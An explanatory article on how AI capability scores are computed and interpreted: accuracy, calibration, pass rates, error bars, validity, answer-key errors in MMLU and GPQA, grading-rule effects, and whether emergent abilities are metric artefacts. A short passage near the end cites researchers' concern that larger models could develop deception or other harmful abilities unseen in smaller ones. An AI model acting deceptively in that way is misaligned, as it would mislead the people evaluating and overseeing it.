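# Accuracy, calibration and pass rates as measures of AI capability

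## What capability scores measure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of items, such as exam questions, programming jobs or errands on a simulated website. They decide whether each output succeeds and condense the results into one or a few numbers. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a fixed way of scoring them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and lawmakers have begun to use benchmarks too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk.

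Many published capability scores measure accuracy, calibration or pass rates. Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its results. When a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Pass rates describe repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. All of these measures start from a record of successes and failures on particular items, but they can rank the same models differently.

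### From a task to a headline number

For example, in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, the model receives a problem as text and produces an output that ends in a number. A grader, in this case a program, compares the number with an answer key and gives the output an item score of 1 or 0. The headline number is the average of the item scores. In other benchmarks, the grader may be a set of unit tests (short programs that run the model's code and check what it does), a person, or another language model that follows a marking scheme.

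Evaluators make choices that can change a model's score without changing the model. The output depends on the wording of the prompt, the tools available and the amount of reasoning the settings allow, and the score depends just as much on the grader. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings with those in HELM, an older collection of results. On ten shared benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.74. On four others, where a program matched free-form answers against a label, the correlation fell to 0.25. The likely cause is that HELM's prompts contained worked examples, which showed the models what format to use. The newer prompts did not, so the program could mark a right answer wrong because of its format. Both correlations are rough because only three models appeared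 in both collections.

Using a language model as the grader adds further variation. In applications to safety and ideology, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that error estimates that ignore the choice of judge model and the phrasing of its instructions were 53 to 70% smaller than corrected ones. Evaluators also choose how to combine item scores into an overall score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, warns in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators, that the choice between the mean over several attempts, the majority answer and the best of k changes what the evaluation measures.

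Once a capability score has been computed, people have to interpret it. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Salaudeen and colleagues call the 75% score a measurement, the interpretation of it as proficiency in competition algebra an evaluation, and the statement "The system has human-level mathematical reasoning" a claim. They compare this claim with a more modest one, that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Olympiad results support the modest claim reasonably well because the techniques overlap. They provide little evidence of common sense or adaptability, which human reasoning also includes, so the claim of human-level reasoning needs a good deal of other evidence.

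### Success probability and repeatability

Language models usually generate text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of weighted options, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. The per-task success probability, p, is the chance that the model succeeds in a single attempt at a given task. If a model would fix a certain bug in 7 out of 10 attempts over the long run, p for that bug is 0.7. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by running the task several times. Because a different prompt or a larger budget can change p, it describes the whole set-up and not the model alone.

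Accuracy with one attempt per task estimates the average of p, the model's chance of success on a task, over the tasks. It doesn't show how p varies between tasks, which determines how reliable the model is in the sense of repeatability, meaning whether it gets the same result again on the same task under the same conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to include robustness, predictability and safety, and measures repeatability separately. It computes (2p − 1)² for each task, using the observed success rate for p, and averages the results over tasks. A task scores 1, meaning perfect repeatability, if the model always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the model succeeds half the time.

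They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks for agents (models that act through tools), setting temperature, which controls randomness, to zero wherever they could. Outcomes still varied, and repeatability was low across all the models. If anything, the measure overstates their repeatability. With five runs, a task whose true p is one half would average 0.2 on this scale instead of 0, because results from a few runs tend to be more lopsided than the underlying probability.

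### Three models on ten tasks

A model's score can depend heavily on the metric, as an invented example shows. Model A has a 50% chance of success on each of ten tasks and states 50% confidence in every answer. Model B always succeeds on five of the tasks and always fails on the other five, and it states 90% confidence in every answer. Model C always succeeds on four and replies "I don't know" to the other six, and it states no confidence levels.

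| Measure (long-run average) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| At least one success in four attempts | 94% | 50% | 40% |
| Four successes in four attempts | 6% | 50% | 40% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Repeatability, (2p − 1)² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 points | 40 points | not defined |

Each of Model A's attempts has a 1 in 2 chance of success, so the chance of four failures in a row is 1 in 16, or about 6%, and the chance of at least one success is about 94%. The chance of four successes is also 1 in 16. Extra attempts do not change the results for B and C, because their probability of success on each question is either 0 or 1. If each wrong answer loses a point, A and B lose as many points as they gain, while C keeps its four points because abstentions are not penalized.

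Someone who can check outputs easily, for example by running tests on code, should choose Model A and let it try four times. Model B is the better choice for work that nobody will check, if the user knows which five tasks it can do. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) argues for looking past accuracy because failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks permit a targeted remedy, while failures that vary from run to run do not. Model C is best where a wrong answer does more damage than no answer, although it has the lowest accuracy of the three.

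Model A has perfect calibration in the table, but it states 50% confidence in every answer, which doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Model B could match its calibration by stating 100% on the tasks it can do and 0% on those it can't, and its confidence would then also be useful. Good calibration and useful confidence are separate properties, and neither requires high accuracy.

The table gives long-run averages, and the results of a single run can differ from them. In one run of the ten tasks, Model A gets exactly five right only about a quarter of the time. It scores higher than Model B in 38% of runs and lower in another 38%. When they tie, an evaluator with one attempt per task can't tell them apart, since both have five passes and five failures. A second attempt begins to separate them, because B repeats its first results exactly, while A matches its own on only half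 of the tasks on average.

### How far chance can move a score

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the one that an endless supply of similar items would give. For an accuracy a on n independent items it is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

The standard error of a 90% accuracy score is about 1 percentage point on 1,000 items and about 2 points on 198 items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval. On the 198-item test, that interval runs from about 86% to 94%. Because both scores have sampling error, two models scoring near 90% on this test would have to differ by nearly six points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

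For ten tasks at 50%, the formula gives a standard error of 16 points for both Model A and Model B, but the causes differ. If an evaluator reruns the test, A's score changes and B's is exactly 50% again. If the evaluator writes ten new tasks of the same kind, B's score changes too, because the new set may contain seven tasks that it can do, or three. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation between answers to the same question prediction noise and variation from the choice of questions data noise. Averaging over many runs removes prediction noise, but only adding questions reduces data noise.

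What belongs in the error bar depends on what the score is for. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula gives a suitable error bar for generalized accuracy. That bar is too wide for benchmark accuracy, especially for Model B, whose score on the fixed ten tasks has no uncertainty. Most claims about capability concern the wider population, so evaluators usually need the wider bar.

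Comparing two models on the same questions makes a difference between them much easier to detect, because models tend to find the same questions hard and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. If the analyst treats the scores as unrelated, two models with around 50% accuracy must be 11 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Matching the results question by question and averaging several answers to each reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Even with prediction noise eliminated, Miller's planning formula gives, under plausible assumptions, a requirement of about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

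Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On a true-or-false question, a temperature of zero turns any success probability above one half into 1 and any below one half into 0, so a model like A behaves like B. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions, which triples in Miller's example. In some cases it also shifts the average score.

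The formula also assumes independent items and a fairly large n, conditions that evaluators easily overlook. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and when Miller allowed for questions that share a passage, the standard error on real results rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that with fewer than a few hundred items the standard method usually produces error bars that are much too small, and they recommend Bayesian and other alternatives. The failure is most obvious at extreme scores, since the formula gives a perfect score an error of zero however short the test.

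### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy for the leading models that their scores crowd together near the top. A floor effect is the same crowding near zero. Both effects hide real differences in ability. A benchmark at its ceiling is called saturated. Desai and colleagues checked for this by measuring the gap between the best and median models on a normalized scale, and they dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the gap was below 0.05.

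Near a ceiling, the few remaining points also become hard to interpret. A model whose true accuracy is 98.5% will get all 198 items of a test right about one time in twenty, so a perfect score does not establish perfect ability even on items of that kind. Near a floor, progress can go unseen for a long time. If a model's success probability on each of ten hard tasks rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%, a single run will still show zero successes 60% of the time. Repeated attempts can reveal rare successes. A study by Phuong and colleagues found the highest scores among outputs the models rarely produced, which means the models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to.

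How much room a benchmark leaves for improvement depends on the metric as well as the items. Suppose that an improved version of Model A succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task instead of 0.5. Its accuracy rises by 30 points. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts rises by only 6 points, from 94% to 99.8%, while its chance of succeeding in all four rises from 6% to 41%. A benchmark that has saturated under one metric may therefore still separate models under another.

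### Three kinds of validity

A score can be precise, repeatable and well below the ceiling, and still be poor evidence for the claim it is used to support. The professional standards for testing in American education and psychology, which Shepard (2016) discusses, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. A benchmark therefore has no validity in itself, and GSM8K scores may be good evidence about school arithmetic but weak evidence about legal reasoning. Shepard describes how validity theory, starting in the 1970s, gradually moved away from assigning separate types of validity evidence to separate types of test. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the types apart because, in practice, different claims need different evidence. Three of these types come up constantly in AI evaluation.

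Content validity is the extent to which a test's items represent everything the claim covers. AIME, an American mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it would not predict results on problems with large numbers.

Criterion validity is the extent to which a score agrees with another measure that people already have reason to trust, taken at the same time or later. A programming benchmark would have criterion validity for choosing a coding assistant at a company if it ranked ten models in the same order as a ranking by the share of each model's code changes that the company's engineers later accepted.

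A test has construct validity if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Desai and colleagues found a failure of construct validity in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their ranking on reasoning benchmarks than with their ranking on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

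In the same data, a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted the similarity of two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. High scores on two benchmarks with different labels are therefore weaker evidence of two separate abilities than they appear. These results do not establish that knowledge and reasoning are one ability, because models that improve at everything at once would produce the same pattern, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for such a general factor.

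### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest systematic check of how often people who build benchmarks deal with these problems. The review began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out articles that plainly did not fit, leaving 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

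About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore rested on a definition that most researchers would accept. The tasks were also often unlike real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources.

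Exact matching against an answer key was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only method in 40.7%. Language models judged answers in 17.1%, and people rated them in 13.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the other 84%, a reader cannot tell from the published comparison whether the winning model was better or scored higher by chance. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure.

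These counts depend on reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance was a moderate 0.52, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that developers cite often, and it stops in 2024. The figure for statistical tests is probably the most reliable, because finding an error bar takes less interpretation than deciding whether a definition is contested.

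Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations based on their findings. Benchmark authors should define what they want to measure, and keep other skills, such as producing a required file format, from affecting the score. They should choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, report the limits of any data they reuse, and prepare for contamination, in which test items or very similar ones end up in a model's training data. They should also compare models with statistical methods, analyse the models' errors, and argue explicitly that the result is valid. Several items from the accompanying checklist reappear almost word for word in the 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

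Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, which does fairly well. Its developers described both the ability and the task, wrote new problems, had people check them, and reported results over several runs. But they kept no problems secret, and models later did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, a likely sign of contamination. The single score also mixes reading comprehension with reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

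## Multiple-choice accuracy: MMLU and its successors

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was for several years the standard test of how much a language model knows. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The test set contains 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 in every subject.

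Hendrycks and colleagues chose the multiple-choice format because free text is hard to grade and had no standard metric. The model reads the question, preceded by up to five worked examples, and a program takes the most probable next letter from A to D as the answer, without the model writing anything.

Early models had much room to improve on MMLU. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%, and the smaller versions scored near the 25% expected from random guessing. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% by combining the 95th-percentile scores of human test-takers, for exams where such data exist, with educated guesses for the rest. Nobody took MMLU to produce this figure, but CodeSOTA, a site that compiles benchmark results, now treats it as average expert performance.

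MMLU's single percentage for 57 subjects was easy to quote but obscured large differences between them. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by March 2023, but scores rose little after that. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) noted in *MMLU-Pro* that the leading models of early and mid-2024 all scored between 86% and 87%. GPT-4o improved by more than 10% on a mathematics test but gained only one point on MMLU. The highest score that CodeSOTA lists for 2026 is 92.4%, for GPT-5.2.

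### Ten options and harder questions

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to widen the gaps between models' scores again. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They added harder science and engineering questions from other collections, and had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options until most questions had ten. The resulting test has 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%, a gap of about nine points, compared with about one point on MMLU. Scores are generally lower than on MMLU, partly because the filter removed questions that most of the small models could answer.

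MMLU-Pro's extra room for improvement lasted less than two years. Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* ranks Gemini 3 Pro Preview first at 89.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 89.5%. LLM Stats, which also compiles results, lists a record of 89.6% by Qwen3.7 Max.

GPQA instead uses a small number of very hard questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search would not reveal the answer. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on each question with web access. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Evaluators usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

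GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. GPT-6 Astra holds the current record in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%. The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. The last table in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, from September 2026, has 26 models above 90%, and three questions separate first place from fifth.

Artificial Analysis compares these scores with the experts' 65%. This comparison favors the models because the experts scored 65% on the full set, and Diamond leaves out the questions they failed. A model that scores 70% on Diamond has therefore not shown that it beats the experts.

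### What guessing adds

The correction for guessing assumes that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among the m options on the others. Its accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k)/m,

and solving for k gives

k = (a − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

Accuracy can be corrected for guessing by rescaling it so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. An accuracy of 40% then becomes 20% on a test with four options per question and 33% on a test with ten. On MMLU, which has four options, GPT-3's 43.9% falls to 25%, while a score of 90% falls only to 87%.

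The correction for guessing rescales scores without changing the order of models on a test, so it matters mostly when comparing tests with different numbers of options. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 62.7% on MMLU and 35.4% on MMLU-Pro, a fall of 27 points. The corrected scores are about 50% and 28%, treating every MMLU-Pro question as having ten options. Fewer lucky guesses therefore account for about five points of the fall, and harder questions for most of it. GPT-4o's score fell by 16 points, and fewer lucky guesses account for less than one of them.

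Real models often violate the assumption. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options on every question but guesses between the other two. It scores 50%, and the formula credits it with full knowledge of a third of the answers, when it has partial knowledge of all of them. The formula also fails when one wrong option systematically attracts models. Their chance of matching the key can then drop below the guessing rate, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. One of the smaller GPT-3 versions scored 21.6% on MMLU's social science questions, which the formula converts to minus 4.5%.

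The correction is also wrong for a model that sometimes declines to answer, because it subtracts lucky guesses that the model never made. MMLU-Pro's scoring program can instead raise a model's score, because it picks an option at random when it can't find an answer in the output.

### Wrong answer keys

Guessing raises the lowest score to expect on a multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key reduce the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If the key is wrong for 6% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 94%. A model that scores higher may have learned some of the errors, either because its training data included the questions with their wrong answers or because the data contained the same misconceptions that the question writers had.

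Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. They had 14 experts check 100 random questions in each of the 57 subjects. The error rate was above 20% in logical fallacies and college chemistry and reached 57% in virology. Many errors had mundane causes. In chemistry, for example, the software that extracted the questions had sometimes turned the last line of a long question into option A and dropped option D.

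A knowledgeable model will sometimes match the answer key even on faulty questions, because the 6.49% includes unclear questions and questions with two right options. If half of the faulty questions were of this kind and the model matched the key on half of those, the ceiling would be about 95% instead of 93.5%. Either way, a model scoring the 92.4% that CodeSOTA lists could gain very little except by reproducing the key's mistakes.

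Gema and colleagues also report that errors change rankings, but their most striking case is thin evidence of a real change in order. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology on all the questions and first on the sound ones. The 16th place comes from a long public leaderboard, while the first place is a four-way tie in a group of ten models. There were only about 43 sound virology questions, so the ten models' scores on them, from 86% to 93%, differ by at most three questions. The audit does show that the original virology scores badly understated the models' ability, since all ten had scored between 55% and 60%.

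The evidence that models have learned wrong answer keys is suggestive at best. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues read as a possible sign of memorization. The law results can also be explained without memorization. The questions are based on American law but don't state this, which the experts counted as a fault, and a model that assumes American law will match the key.

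Later tests have inherited some of MMLU's errors and added others. While building MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues found 350 wrong answers among the questions they took from MMLU. They also had to remove 1,953 options from those questions that were marked wrong but were correct. Adding more options increases this risk. Some wrong answer keys survived the review. Land and Bikel analysed the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions and flagged questions that stronger models missed more often than weaker ones. They traced some of the faults to MMLU-Pro keys that newer benchmarks had copied unchanged. A panel of strong models, whose verdicts GPT-5.4 combined, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key.

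Error rates differ widely between tests. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, describes an audit of 69,168 questions in 15 Arabic benchmark sets. The audit removed 5.3% of the questions, ranging from 0.6% in one set to 18.2% in another. The most common fault was a wrong answer key. GPQA has no comparable figure. Land and Bikel treated its keys as correct because only specialists can check them. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond suggests that fewer than 4% of that subset's keys are wrong, unless the model has learned some of the errors.

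Removing bad questions can change the ranking of models, depending on how close their scores are and which questions each one gets wrong. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical questions, removing 125 flagged items raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite a much larger effect in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which about 5% of the questions are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score on the original version to the second-highest on the corrected one.

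Automatic checks cannot yet replace reading the questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs on 373 MMLU questions that experts had already checked. The signs caught between two and four of the nine known flaws, a sample too small to establish a reliable detection rate. Checks that start from the questions models miss also skip any question on which every model matches the answer key, a limitation *Jais 3* acknowledges. They would therefore not detect a wrong key that all the models have learned.

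### Five points or half the errors

A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% is a gain of five percentage points, and it halves the number of errors. The gain in points measures how many more questions the model gets right. The share of errors removed is more useful to someone who has to find and fix the mistakes, because it measures how much that work has shrunk. The same gain in points removes a larger share of the errors near the top of the scale. A rise from 50% to 55%, for example, removes only a tenth of them. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI recorded 85.6% for GPT-5 and 95.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 9.6 points that removes two-thirds of the errors.

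Correcting for guessing does not change the second reading, because 90% and 95% become 86.7% and 93.3%, and the errors still halve. But if 4% of the answer keys are wrong and the model never matches them, its genuine errors fall from 6% to 1%, a reduction of five-sixths. The result also depends on few questions when the test is short. On Diamond's 198 questions, halving the errors from 10% to 5% means going from about 20 misses to 10.

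### One model, several scores

Writing out its reasoning before answering can change a model's score substantially. GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro when it had to answer immediately and 72.6% when it could reason first. On MMLU, where more of the questions test recall, reasoning first raised its score by 1.5 points.

Smaller changes of wording matter less, at least for strong models. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU, and by 11 in the worst case. On MMLU-Pro, scores typically varied by about 2 points, and always by less than 4. Small models can be much less stable. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four versions of the same MMLU-Pro prompt. The gap between the best and worst version was 1.4 points for Mistral 7B and 26 points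 for a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The 26-point gap may partly reflect the set-up, which cut answers off after 32 tokens (roughly, short words), too soon for a model that reasons at length before answering.

The order of the options affects scores because models pick some letters more often than others, as Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 by moving the right answers to different positions. A model that can answer half of the questions and picks A on the rest scores 62.5% if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, 100% if they are all at A, and 50% if they are all at D. Shuffling the options removes the advantage of favouring a particular letter. Vals AI publishes two sample prompts for GPQA that contain the same physics question, with the right answer at C in one and at D in the other.

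Such differences can add up to a large discrepancy in published results. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model of October 2024. The research group Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs of the model, and Vals AI lists 59%. Epoch AI attributes the gap between its result and Anthropic's to evaluation settings, but could not identify which ones because developers often don't publish their prompts.

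The rule that extracts an answer from the output can have a larger effect than any of these. Karmakar and Chatterjee discovered this through a defect in their own software. They gave five small models 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, and asked them to think step by step and put the letter on the last line. The program marked an output right only if the output, or its last line, began with the right letter. Many outputs opened with a word such as "Looking" and gave the letter in the middle of a sentence, so the program marked them wrong even if the answer was right. All five models scored between 9.8% and 19.8%, below the 25% expected from chance.

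Karmakar and Chatterjee then scored the same outputs with a rule that searches backwards through the text for a standalone letter. The scores rose to between 47.2% and 71.2%, and no model scored below chance. They also tried a rule that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is". In a third method, they asked the model for a final answer after its reasoning and allowed it to produce only a letter from A to D.

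| Model | Prompts without reasoning | First-letter rule | Phrase search | Forced final letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

The choice of rule changes the ranking as well as the scores. Qwen comes first with a forced final letter and last with the phrase search, because the search mishandled its repetitive outputs. Random guessing should score about 25%, and five models scored well below that, which points to a fault in the marking. A rule that lowered a strong model's score by ten points would have been much harder to notice. The experiment doesn't show how common such faults are, but Desai and colleagues' comparison of old and new rankings, described earlier,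 suggests this was not an isolated case.

### The case for multiple choice

Defenders of multiple choice say that it is cheap, objective and repeatable, and that it often ranks models in the same order as harder tests do. It is clearly cheap. At the prices and token counts that Vals AI lists, GPT-5.6 Sol costs at most ten cents per GPQA question, or about $20 for all of Diamond, and a few lines of code can grade the answers. It is only partly objective. Two people who apply the same key and extraction rule to the same outputs will get the same score, but someone has to choose the rule, and the key can be wrong.

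Scores are usually repeatable too, despite the Claude case. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond and got scores close to those the developers reported: 84.8% versus 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.7% versus 71.1% for Qwen 3, and 51.3% versus 48.6% for Mistral Large. Chance could easily produce differences of that size on the benchmark's 198 questions.

The claim about rankings holds best when the models differ widely. In Vals AI's table, the scores of OpenAI's models rise in order of release, from 30.6% for GPT-3.5 through about 50% for the first GPT-4o, 73% for o1 and 86% for GPT-5 to 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues tested five models on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and the two rankings did not conflict. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two tests share many questions. They also share a format, and Desai and colleagues linked sharing a format to similar rankings.

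A fairer trial compares multiple choice with a test in another format. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the results of 72 models to group MMLU-Pro questions on which the models' results rose and fell together. They compared scores on each group with scores on GPQA and on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Scores on questions that need several steps of calculation correlated with scores on both, while scores on questions of recall or conceptual explanation correlated only weakly with either. Multiple choice can therefore substitute for a harder test when its questions draw on similar skills, but an overall MMLU-Pro score mixes questions that do with questions that don't. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to propose descriptions of the groups, and they treat the result as descriptive.

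The claim about rankings no longer holds among the leading models. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks two questions above Claude Fable 5.1 in Vals AI's GPQA table, although Fable costs more than ten times as much per token. Such a small gap is no reason to think that Flash is better at science or that Fable's higher price buys nothing. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and attributes the problem to building tests from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can finish in hours and still do better than AI. It argues that new benchmarks must give up at least one of these features, and acknowledges that they will be slower and more expensive to build.

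## Exact-match accuracy and sudden jumps in ability

Many tests require a model to write an answer, such as a sum or a date, instead of choosing from a list. The simplest way to grade the output is exact match, which gives 1 if the output is identical to the answer key and 0 otherwise. In 2022, researchers reported that some all-or-nothing scores like this stayed near chance as models got larger, then rose sharply. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the models' abilities jumped or the metric made steady progress look sudden.

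### Abilities that small models seemed to lack

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. The training loss measures how badly they do this, and it falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores on particular tasks can instead jump suddenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three-digit addition as an example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%.

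Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model of the same general design, later beat chance.

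The model size at which an ability appears can vary. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger models had not, possibly because its training data was better.

The claim mattered for safety because developers often test small models to learn what to expect from large ones. If those tests can't predict that a larger model will be able to add, they may also fail to predict dangerous abilities. Ganguli and colleagues warned that large models could develop harmful abilities that smaller ones lacked. Wei and colleagues listed deception and producing harmful content among the possible risks.

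### From tokens to whole answers

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match could disguise gradual gains on long answers, but they considered this an incomplete explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical model. Let q be the chance that the model gets any one token of the answer right. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, then

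q = exp(−(c/N)^b),

where b and c are positive constants, and q rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. An answer of L tokens is an exact match only if every token is right. If errors are independent, this has probability

q^L,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − q). For an answer of five tokens, the two measures compare as follows.

| Chance that each token is right (q) | Whole answer right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
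|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Exact-match accuracy rises by more with each wrong token removed. Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability q, independently of the others. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 removes one wrong token on average but raises exact match only from 0.2% to 3%. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 also removes one wrong token on average, and raises exact match from 8% to 33%.

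The curve q^L is continuous, but its steepness, the floor effect and the small number of models plotted all help make it look like a jump. At q = 0.3, a model will score zero on 100 questions about 78% of the time. OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so most of the rise could fall between two neighboring points.

Exact match on long answers is a nonlinear metric, because equal gains in q produce unequal gains in the score. Multiple-choice accuracy is discontinuous. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 49% to 51%, the item score jumps from 0 to 1, while a continuous metric, such as the probability itself, rises by two percentage points. A whole benchmark's score jumps this way only if many items flip at about the same model size.

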